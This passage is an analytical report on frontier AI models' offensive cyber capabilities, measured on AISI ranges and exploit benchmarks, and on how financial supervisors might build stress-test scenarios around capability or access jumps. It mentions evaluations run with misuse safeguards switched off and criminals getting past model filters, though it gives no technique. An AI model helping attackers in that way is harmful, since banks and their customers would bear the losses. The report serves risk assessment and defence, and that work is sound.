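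Testing for a capability jump means fitting the earlier trend, predicting the next score and comparing the prediction with the result. If a measure doubles every *D* months, its predicted value after *t* months is *H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*), where *H*₀ is the starting value. A new model that scores *S* is *D* × log₂(*S*/*H*) months ahead of the trend. The result counts as a jump if this lead is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the trend.

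AISI tracks a measure that suits this test, the time horizon. This is the time a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model still completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep the results comparable over time.

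In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. A supervisor who wrote a one-year scenario from the November figure would have needed to double the forecast three months later, even though no model had yet broken the trend.

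Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Sonnet 4.5 came out about six months before Mythos Preview, but it was not the best model at hacking at the time. If the best model had a time horizon four times as long as Sonnet 4.5's, or 64 minutes, the faster trend would have reached about 2.6 hours by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. If its true time horizon was eight hours, this rough calculation puts it nearly eight months ahead of that trend.

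This result passes the test for a jump fairly comfortably. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time of its trend stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even the fastest of these trends would have predicted a time horizon of less than three hours. The size of the jump is much less certain, because it depends on six tasks for which AISI had few human timings. The tasks also could not measure the models' full ability, because without the token limit the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

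Other estimates suggest 4.7 months was a reasonable baseline. AISI used data from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and put the doubling time for offensive cyber skills at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Adding Mythos Preview to the METR data shortened the software doubling time only slightly, to 4 months. The jump may therefore have been larger in hacking than in general software work, though a single model rarely changes a long trend much.

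AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. If the break was isolated, later models' scores should rise from the new level at the old pace, but if the trend is now faster, the gap between them and the old trend line should keep widening. A supervisor writing a scenario in May 2026 could not have known which to expect and would have needed a version for each.

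### When a smooth gain looks sudden

ExploitGym seems to show an even bigger jump. Mythos Preview exploited more than ten times as many of the intended flaws as Opus 4.6, a model only about two months older. But the benchmark was new, so there was no earlier trend to fit and the test for a jump does not strictly apply. The jump also looks smaller when GPT-5.4 is included, because its total of 54 successes falls between the two. Counting exploits of any flaw, not just the intended ones, lowers the increase to about sixfold.

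Some of the increase may also come from the benchmark's scoring, which gives no credit for an almost finished exploit. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. At 66% per step, it completes about 1.6% of exploits, close to the score of Opus 4.6. At 84%, it completes 17.5%, the score of Mythos Preview. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore produce a tenfold rise in successes.

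The rise still matters to a bank, because a criminal cannot do much with nine-tenths of an exploit either. Gradual progress in a model's skill can therefore cause a sudden change in the danger. But such a threshold is easier to anticipate than a true break. AISI publishes the average number of steps each model completes on The Last Ones, so a supervisor who tracks that number can see models nearing the end of the attack before any of them finishes it.

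Scores can also fall without a loss of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 of the intended flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. A trend fitted to those two models alone would suggest that AI was getting worse at writing exploits, even though Mythos Preview managed 157 on the same benchmark.

### Results from autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on several exploit benchmarks. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports further tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a new cyber range. The testers switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse for OpenAI's exploit benchmarks and AISI's range.

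| Test | Source | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, older flaws | OpenAI | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | OpenAI | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber, real software and devices | Irregular | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks in many stages | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
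| Zero Energy, completed runs | AISI | 0% | 100% |

The two ExploitBench rows differ because they test flaws of different ages. During training, models may have read about the older flaws and even the finished exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company therefore built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed over the summer. Both models did much worse on it, but the gap between them widened from less than a third to a factor of seven. With only 20 flaws, the exact factor is unreliable, but the older version made both models look better than they were and hid most of the difference between them.

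OpenAI's ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, in which Mythos Preview solved 17%. OpenAI ran its own models in its own research environment or through its commercial interface, and reported the best score across effort settings. The increase from Sol to Astra is informative, but the increase from 17% to 42% could partly reflect different test conditions.

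FrontierCyber is the most realistic of these exploit tests, because it uses current products and nobody has planted a flaw in them. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the top difficulty class, "Elite". Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%). Irregular assigned these classes by predicted difficulty, so expert judgement about which targets AI will find hard seems rather unreliable.

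Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI reached a different conclusion, based on assessments led by its own experts. In one of them, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. Both conclusions may be correct, since the targets and set-ups differed. A scenario in which AI breaks through good defences is therefore plausible, but it would be premature to assume that AI can breach every strong target.

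Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

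AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. The result was a jump relative to that expectation, but a range that goes from no successes to all successes cannot show how large the jump was. Time and cost are more useful measures. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours in the headline refers to the single fastest run, which cost about $50. For a scenario, the median is the better guide to what an attacker could expect.

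### Where the gain comes from

Scores can rise between versions of the same model. The Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower was a later version of a model AISI had already tested, and AISI warned that such versions can change its estimate of what the best models can do. A supervisor who watches only for product launches could miss such a jump.

More computing power per attempt also raises scores, and it helps strong models most. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 stopped finding new exploits after about half an hour, at roughly 15, while Mythos Preview was still finding them well after the second hour. An attacker with a large budget may get results that a standard test has not recorded. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times its limit for short tasks, and still thinks performance would improve beyond that.

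Results also depend on the software around the model, which lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. AISI deliberately uses a simple version and says that better software would achieve more. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models did not have. This file may account for part of the difference between 15 and 157, but nobody has published how much it contributed.

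Wider access to a model doesn't raise its benchmark score, even though it can increase the danger more quickly than a better model can. Wang and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safety filters on and ordinary instructions, and it produced no exploits. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had taken any action. A criminal who found a reliable way past those filters would gain much of the ability behind the score of 120 without changing the score.

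### How far behind free models are

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it or withdraw it. The time between the release of a frontier model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability is therefore an estimate of how long defenders have before criminals can use that ability freely.

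In summer 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the lag appears to have shortened.

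If the same lag applied to later models, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would follow between January and April 2027. But AISI measured the lag against models from before the spring jump and cautioned that it did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat that jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model whose developer planned to release the weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the frontier both at writing exploits and on The Last Ones. The test came only three months after Mythos Preview, so the result is consistent with the lag.

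Lower prices can widen access even when ability does not improve. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker who needs only these simpler steps can try them against many more targets for the same money. The lag also applies only if criminals wait for a legal release. They do not have to wait if they steal a frontier model or buy illicit access to one.

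### No one fighting back

The most important thing missing from these tests is an active defender. A bank has a security team that watches for suspicious activity, disconnects infected computers and changes stolen passwords while an attack is under way. On The Last Ones, a model can set off any number of alarms without consequence. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching or responding. It is therefore hard to tell from Zero Energy's results whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access on a live network.

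GPT-6 Astra outperformed its predecessor on almost every skill that Irregular measured, but it avoided detection no more often. If this holds on real networks, firms that detect intruders quickly have kept more of their advantage than firms that rely on keeping them out. However, the evidence comes from a small set of short tasks, and a faster attacker leaves defenders less time to react to an alarm.

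The ranges are also easier than real networks in other ways. Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users and is smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to its internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively began with a foothold. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside separately in the next version. ExploitGym gives the model the flaw to exploit, whereas a real attacker would first have to find it.

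Other limits made the tests harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy, a small network offers fewer ways in, and there were no employees to deceive by email. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. That is reasonable for their technical skill, but less so for their success against a bank with a good security team.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

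Reports of real attacks can show whether laboratory results hold in practice, but they arrive late and cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September attacks had still not risen to match the record number of patches. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

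Attackers were not exploiting a larger share of the known flaws than before, but the danger could still have grown. If the number of known flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, firms face twice as many exploited flaws and have to find them among twice as many patches.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined tools originally built for red teams with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. This is compatible with the earlier reports, because an attacker can use AI to try stolen passwords and old flaws at far more firms without exploiting newly discovered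 flaws.

These reports support the view that AI mainly accelerates old methods, which the NCSC also takes in its annual review. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Even the frontier models that reached real systems during developers' tests over the summer mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. This view is consistent with most supervisors' message that firms should follow the existing rules, but faster.

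The case for a step change rests mainly on the laboratory results. In eight months, the best models went from completing an attack on a weakly defended network with a planted route to breaking into a hardened network with no planted route. AISI also observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools on Zero Energy, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response on the day AISI released these results, a week after it had described the attacks in the field as familiar.

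The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look because they concern different attackers. AISI tested the newest models with their safeguards off. Most criminals in autumn 2026 had cheaper and older models, as expected from a lag of several months. They also had little reason to develop new techniques while old ones still worked. That their attacks were not novel is therefore good evidence about the current threat to an ordinary firm, but weak evidence about what the same criminals could do with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Evidence of repeated attacks on well-defended firms through flaws newly discovered by AI would help settle the matter, as would results from cyber ranges in which a competent security team fights back. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its tests.

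## Scenarios written around frontier AI

A benchmark score can show a supervisor how well a model attacks a test network, but a written scenario has to describe who would use the model against banks and what would then happen to everyone else. The fullest published attempt, an appendix to the European Systemic Risk Board's July report, contains three short narratives in order of severity. Other authorities have mostly announced exercises without publishing a scenario.

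The ESRB wrote its narratives to help people discuss how frontier AI could affect the financial system. It did not say how likely any of them was, and it warned against reading them as predictions or as steps in an escalation. They also contain hardly any numbers. One bank fails and spies need three months to establish themselves, but the ESRB does not specify how many firms lose a service, for how long, or how much money customers withdraw.

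### Money leaving smaller institutions

In the mildest narrative, criminals, some linked to states, attack for money. They steal assets, order large transfers or use ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. They target small and medium-sized banks, other small financial firms and crypto companies, which tend to have both weak security and assets that are easy to move.

The criminals can buy what dark-web sellers advertise as limited versions of frontier models, but nobody is sure whether these are genuine or relabelled ordinary models. No institution in the EU is authorised to access the genuine models.

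Direct losses are small at most banks, although one fails and goes into resolution, the procedure by which authorities wind up or restructure a failing bank. Several crypto companies lose so much data that some go bankrupt. The larger harm comes when customers who have lost nothing move their deposits from small banks to bigger ones, in case their own bank is next, and investors shift money from EU firms to firms abroad. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller institutions, which raises their borrowing costs and drives more money out.

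A cyber stress test focused on individual firms would miss most of this, because it ends when the bank restores its systems. A small bank could restore everything on time and still lose its depositors. To test the narrative properly, a supervisor would have to combine the cyber scenario with a liquidity test, which checks whether a bank has enough cash to meet withdrawals.

The November attacks in the UK, in which criminals used open-weight and illegally resold models, support the scenario's assumption about access. Its choice of victims looks less certain. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on large South Korean banks, including Shinhan and KB Kookmin, that exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. The attackers reportedly used advanced AI tools. A scenario that spares large banks because they are better defended may therefore understate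 the risk to them.

### Spies who leave everything running

In the espionage narrative, a few states with strong cyber capabilities keep frontier models to themselves. Their intelligence services get the best versions through government contracts with AI developers and use them against large EU banks, central banks and supervisors. Within three months, the services have several hidden footholds in most of these institutions. The EU tries to obtain comparable models for its financial authorities but fails.

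Everything keeps working, and large banks generally dismiss the oddities they notice in their systems as noise. The ECB and several national central banks detect more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. The harm builds slowly as foreign firms receive stolen plans and commercial information, beat EU banks in tenders and negotiations, and take market share from them. Customers also lose trust if they learn that someone has been copying their data.

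This narrative is closer to a capability jump than to an access jump, since the attackers are the usual intelligence services with much better tools. It would make a poor cyber stress test, because every payment would arrive on time, every bank would stay within its impact tolerance, and there would be nothing to restore. A supervisor would learn more by using a red team to test whether a bank detects the intrusion.

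In this narrative, a spy inside a supervisory authority could also read its confidential files from cyber stress tests, which show how slowly each bank recovers and where its backups are weak. The case for keeping individual results secret depends on the authority's ability to protect them. Authorities could run their own exercise to work out which files they would have to treat as stolen and which banks they would need to warn.

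### A leaked model and the payment system

In the most severe narrative, a state obtains a fully working copy of a frontier model. Intelligence agencies know this and expect the model to leak more widely within months, but they wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against the defence, energy and water industries.

The state instead looks for ways into the systems that process payments and settle securities trades, and prepares a disinformation campaign to run alongside the attack. Some operators detect some of the intrusions, but they miss the more sophisticated ones and have no common system for sharing signs of an AI-driven attack. The state realises it can no longer hide its use of the model and may soon lose its exclusive access to it, so it attacks earlier than planned, using whatever access to the systems it has gained. While the operators are struggling, it deliberately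 leaks the model so that criminals and politically motivated hackers can join in.

This scenario is an access jump in two steps, in which a state first obtains the model and then leaks it. No AI system becomes more capable. The ESRB describes the attacker once as a state with second-tier cyber capability and once as highly capable. The first description fits the scenario better, because a second-tier state has more to gain from somebody else's model.

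The timing of the attack is the most useful idea in the narrative. An attacker with exclusive access has a reason to wait and prepare, but loses it when others are about to get the same tool. An approaching leak can therefore trigger an attack before anyone else has the tool. In a test, the first warning of wider access may come very late, and the damage may come in two waves. One skilled attacker would hit the core infrastructure, and then many less skilled attackers would hit whoever is still recovering.

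As written, though, the narrative cannot serve as a stress test, because the ESRB has already decided that the operators' contingency arrangements fail to absorb the attack and the disruption becomes systemic. A supervisor would want to find out whether those arrangements would fail. A test designer would have to end the narrative before they do and give it to the operators, with enough detail about what had broken for them to respond.

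### What other authorities have announced

The Bank of England announced its plans in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) outlines them. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, which will look at how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore services. In a separate exercise in December 2026, financial authorities will practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents, all involving frontier AI. The Bank has published the subject of each exercise but no storyline.

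In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding financial firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In October, CMORG ran a sector-wide simulation of a related crisis, disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter.

AI is also an option for the next round of the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but the Bank has not decided. This separate exercise tests how banks, insurers and investors would affect one another in a market crisis. The current round includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, which is nearly the reverse of a capability jump.

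The G7's plans are vaguer still. Its finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, and the next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said they had approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a simulated crisis without touching live systems. Colliander reports that the G7 exercises will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how financial authorities respond. According to a Japanese official cited by Colliander, the G7 will use the results to revise its crisis handbooks. Private firms may take part, depending on the scenario.

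The official communiqué recorded only that ministers had discussed the effect of frontier models on cyber risk and ways to strengthen collective preparedness, according to Radiocor's *G7*. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) noted that the dates, length and scenarios of the planned exercises remain unpublished. The G7 can build on a recent simulation of a large cyberattack across member countries, which its Cyber Expert Group completed on 18 May, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). That was only six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the organisers had probably planned most of it without the new models in mind.

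The ECB has left the writing to banks. In an annex to her July letter, Buch listed four kinds of exercise that could help them check their preparedness:

- attacks at high speed and in high volume
- broad compromise through zero-days
- ransomware or destructive attacks
- disruption of a supply chain or cloud service

She called regular testing of crisis and recovery arrangements essential, but offered these particular exercises for banks to consider. She also advised banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences. Banks had run exercises on ransomware and cloud failures for years, so AI has most influence on the first two items. Each bank can decide how fast "high speed" is, which will make the results hard to compare.

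| Exercise | Who takes part | What is public | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Systemic Risk Board narratives | Nobody, as they are discussion material | Three storylines, with no likelihoods and few numbers | Published in July |
| ECB exercise types | Individual banks | A list of four types | Published in July |
| CMORG simulation | UK financial sector | The subject | Held in October |
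| Bank of England exercise on concurrent incidents | Financial authorities | The subject | Due in December |
| Bank of England stress test | Firms and the wider sector | The subject | Planned for 2027 |
| G7 tabletop drills | Financial authorities, perhaps private firms | The general purpose | Agreed, with no date |

Only the ESRB has published anything resembling storylines, and it did not intend them as tests. Authorities have reason to withhold a scenario before an exercise, since participants would prepare for it. But this secrecy means outsiders cannot yet judge whether the planned tests will simulate a sudden jump in AI capability or just an ordinary outage attributed to AI.

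### The parts of a jump scenario

Judging by the published material, designers have to choose a trigger for the scenario. It may be the release of a much stronger model, or a theft, leak or price cut that gives more people access to an existing one. The trigger determines how much warning there can be. Designers also have to decide what participants hear in advance and whether it is true. In the ESRB's infrastructure narrative, for example, the intelligence agencies warn about the wrong industries.

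The designer then has to decide who gains access and when. A scenario in which "criminals have AI" is too vague to test anything. Three groups with a stolen model create different problems than three hundred would, and it also matters whether defenders learn of the theft before the first attack or a day after it.

Scenarios should specify defenders' access to AI models separately. All three ESRB narratives assume that EU institutions have no useful access to comparable models. That was reasonable in early June but is too simple for a test in 2027, when a large bank may have a restricted model while its payroll supplier has none. The events of June also showed that a developer can switch a model off for every customer at once, so a scenario can have defenders lose access halfway through.

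The scenario should identify the software or supplier that fails and the services that stop, but it doesn't need to explain how the attack works. Supervisors in the EU can look for shared suppliers in the registers of technology contracts that financial firms keep under DORA. The ESRB cautions that the registers may omit open-source components and suppliers further down the chain, and that some firms do not have to keep one. A product's market share gives a first idea of how many firms a flaw in it could affect at once.

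The opening of the scenario needs a timetable in hours, because a bank cannot spend a day deciding whether to disconnect from a payment system. Later stages can move in days, as unpaid bills and unprocessed trades pile up. The ESRB's narratives include almost no timings, and without them a bank can answer every question sensibly and still act too late.

The scenario needs a separate script for public confidence. The ESRB expects repeated or simultaneous disruptions to make the system look fragile, even if each is brief, and to prompt people to move their money. Participants should therefore see what customers see, including false rumours.

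Finally, authorities have to make decisions within the scenario, such as whether to keep a payment system open late, tell the public which banks are affected, or ask an AI developer to restrict a model. If they only observe, the results depend on the untested assumption that they would act correctly and on time.

### A worked example

Imagine a country with 40 banks. The numbers here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy; finding defensible ones is a separate problem.

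Thieves have copied a restricted frontier model, and on Sunday night they start selling it. The model is three months old and has not improved. By Monday morning several dozen criminal groups have it, and the developer has not noticed the theft. Of the 40 banks, the ten largest use the same model legally to find and repair flaws, while the other 30 have only weaker public models. Twenty-four of the banks exchange payment files with employers through the same program, which has an undiscovered flaw. Each bank plans to hire the country's only specialist recovery company if it loses its payment service. That company can help four banks at a time and needs two days for each.

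| Time | What happens | What participants have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 06:00 | Three banks find altered account numbers in their wage payments. Each believes it is the only victim. | Whether to stop all payments or risk paying thieves |
| Monday, 10:00 | Twelve banks have lost the service. Their technicians work out that they share a program. | Whether to disconnect the twelve, and whether to warn the other twelve users |
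| Monday, 20:00 | The developer discovers the theft and suspends the model for everyone, including the ten largest banks. | Authorities: what to tell banks, and whether to ask for defenders' access back |
| Tuesday | The software company issues a patch. By evening the first four banks have restored their service. | Whether to install the patch untested or wait |
| Wednesday | Attackers return to any bank that reconnected without the patch. In this run, that is all four. False posts claim that deposits have vanished. | How to reassure customers, including those of banks with no problem |
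| Thursday evening | Four more banks are back. Eight are waiting for four places at the recovery company. | Who goes first, and who has the authority to choose |
| Friday | It is payday, and eight banks still cannot process wages. Withdrawals rise at small banks that nobody has attacked. | Whether to offer emergency overdrafts, and who bears the losses |
| The following Monday | The last four banks finish their recovery. | What proof of safety others should require before they reconnect |

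Participants would receive one row at a time. Whether the attackers return on Wednesday should depend on what each bank decided on Tuesday. A bank that installed the patch would avoid the second attack but might have to deal with an outage caused by the patch. The example has no technical instructions, and they would not help anyone answer the questions in the last column.

The same template works for a capability jump. Suppose a developer warns the authorities that its unreleased model is far ahead of the trend, and that a hostile state probably has something similar. Six weeks later, that state attacks a single well-defended payment system and destroys its backups. This scenario has no crowd of criminals and no queue for specialists. The hard questions are how the authorities used their six weeks' notice and how the country can make payments without reliable records.

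### If the outage would be the same anyway

One objection is that AI adds nothing to these scenarios, since cyber stress tests begin after the attacker has succeeded. Even people close to the subject stress that the risk is familiar. UK Finance (2026) noted that the Bank's July stability report expressed concern about AI but did not present cyber risk as new. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, remarks that the G7's planned scenarios look much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. The scenarios are unpublished, so this comparison can only apply to their general outline.

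Existing plans also fail in scenarios built around other threats. In December the head of the FCA, Nikhil Rathi, said Britain was not ready for cyber and hybrid attacks after firms' plans failed in a simulated assault on cables and satellites (YAC News, *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks*, 2026). Sweden's financial supervisor surveyed 50 firms and found gaps in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans, Colliander reports. A firm can discover that its recovery plan is incomplete from a much simpler scenario than one built around frontier AI.

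The objection holds for a single outage at a single bank, but AI can change how many outages there are, how quickly they develop and whether the attackers come back, all of which affect which recovery plans work. In the example, every bank has the same reasonable plan and would recover in two days if it were the only victim. If *n* banks need help, the recovery company can take *c* at a time, and each recovery takes *L* days, the last bank is back after *L* × *n*/*c* days, with *n*/*c* rounded up to a whole number. For twelve banks that is 2 × 12/4 = 6 days. If attackers hit four of them a second time, the company has sixteen recoveries to do and needs eight days, even though each recovery still takes two.

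Fast attacks can defeat other plans too. A bank may require senior managers to approve any decision to disconnect a critical system. This is sensible if an intruder needs days to move from the first computer to the important ones, but an intruder who needs only an hour may reach them before the managers can decide. The ESRB describes the resulting choice between giving attackers more time inside the bank's systems and letting an automatic response cut them off, which risks interrupting services that were working.

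Patching has the same problem. Colliander cites an IMF finding that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software companies had barely fixed a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from the year before. The figure does not separate AI's contribution from other causes, but whatever the cause, a bank cannot rely on having a week to test patches before attacks begin.

A recovery plan that restores a system exactly as it was also restores the flaw that let the attacker in, so it works only if the attacker has moved on. The November attacks in the UK suggest that this is a practical concern. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the attackers tried the internet-facing systems of one organisation after another, and that successful break-ins gave them footholds for further automated attacks. A bank facing such attackers has to close the way in before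 it reconnects, even if that slows the first recovery.

A designer could write all three conditions into a scenario without mentioning AI. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024, for example, disabled many firms at once without an attacker. To test whether AI matters to a scenario, a designer can delete every reference to it from the draft and see whose answers would change. In the worked example, the technicians at most of the banks would do much the same work. But the ten largest banks would no longer lose a defensive tool on Monday night, and the authorities would have no developer to call, no stolen model to explain to the public and no reason to expect a growing number of attackers. Frontier AI therefore belongs most clearly in exercises for authorities, such as the Bank's in December and the G7's. In a recovery test for a single bank, the supervisor would do better to specify the number of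 other victims, the hours available and the attackers' return, and can mention AI briefly to explain why those conditions are credible.

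## Setting severity without a historical record

In the worked example, twelve banks lost their payment service in one morning, a number chosen to make the arithmetic easy. In a real test the supervisor has to defend such numbers, because banks will spend money in response to the results. A scenario is usually expected to be severe but plausible, since every bank will pass a test that is too mild and a bank's board can reasonably ignore one that is absurd. Economists can measure the severity and plausibility of a recession scenario against decades of data, but there is no such record for an attacker using an AI model that did not exist last year.

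### Severity when there is a past

Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, define severity as the size of a shock compared with a reference point, such as a past crisis, and plausibility as how likely so extreme an event is. They score the scenarios of the EU-wide solvency tests in two ways. The backward-looking score is 100 if, say, unemployment rises as high as in the worst past crisis, and 0 if it matches the average mild downturn. For the forward-looking score, they fit a statistical model of the economy and measure how far they must distort its normal pattern of shocks to produce the scenario. This score runs from 0.5 (no distortion) to 1. The 2023 scenario scored about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. Earlier research had described a scenario at 0.83 as "unlikely but not completely implausible".

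Even with this much data, the ranking depends on the method. When Figueres and colleagues accounted for the financial risk already present at the start of each scenario, the 2025 scenario looked slightly more severe than the 2023 one.

These scores grade a scenario that somebody has already written. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, decide first how implausible a scenario may be, then search for the most damaging one within that limit. From historical data they estimate the average *μ* of each risk factor, such as economic output or an exchange rate, and a covariance matrix *C*, which describes how much the factors vary and how they move together. The distance of a scenario *r* from normal conditions, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is

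*d*(*r*) = √[(*r* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*)]

For a single factor, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several factors, it also depends on whether they move in their usual combination. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.8, so they normally rise and fall together. The distance is 2.1 if both fall by two standard deviations, but 6.3 if one falls and the other rises by that amount, because such moves are rare in the data.

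The tester then chooses a maximum distance *k*, and a computer searches every scenario within that distance for the one with the lowest expected profit. A larger *k* allows more severe and less plausible scenarios.

Breuer and colleagues tried this on a €1 million portfolio of Swiss franc loans, from which the bank expected a profit of about €16,000. A typical hand-picked scenario, a 3% economic contraction, barely reduced the profit of the riskier version of the portfolio, to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that the rules required against the loans. The main danger was a sharp rise in the franc, which would leave borrowers owing more than they could pay, and a test based only on recession would have missed it.

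The franc did rise. In a slightly wider search, the worst case had the euro at 1.19 francs, and the euro fell below that in the summer of 2011. The method was less good at judging how unlikely a shock was. It placed the 3% recession 5.42 standard deviations from the average, and under a normal distribution a recession that deep would happen about once in 30 million years. Output in the euro area fell by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. Historical data can therefore help a tester find a bank's weaknesses even when the data give a poor estimate of the odds.

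### Why the method fails for a new attacker

The search requires an average and a covariance matrix, and nobody can estimate either for AI-enabled attacks. Suppose one risk factor is the number of banks that AI-enabled attackers disable in the same week. If that number has always been zero, its variance is zero and the distance formula has no solution. If it has reached one once, a scenario with twelve banks is so many standard deviations away that any sensible limit would exclude it as implausible, simply because an attack that large has not happened yet.

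Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, allow for the possibility that the estimated distribution is wrong. They search for the worst distribution within a set distance of a reference distribution, using a measure called relative entropy. This helps if the reference underestimates the probability of a danger, but not if it gives the danger zero probability. Any distribution that gives the danger a positive probability is then infinitely far from the reference, so the search excludes it.

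Where cyber data do exist, the figures keep changing. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cites a collection of 3,549 flaws with known exploits. For 2018 the median time to exploit was 771 days. By 2021 it was down to 68 days, by 2023 to about five, and by 2025 to zero. An average over those years would not describe any of them, and a fitted trend also misses the recent values. An exponential curve fits the decline closely (*R*² = 0.98) but does not reach one day until 2028, three years after the actual median reached zero. Much of the fall came before AI models were good at writing exploits, so the figures do not show what a jump in AI capability adds.

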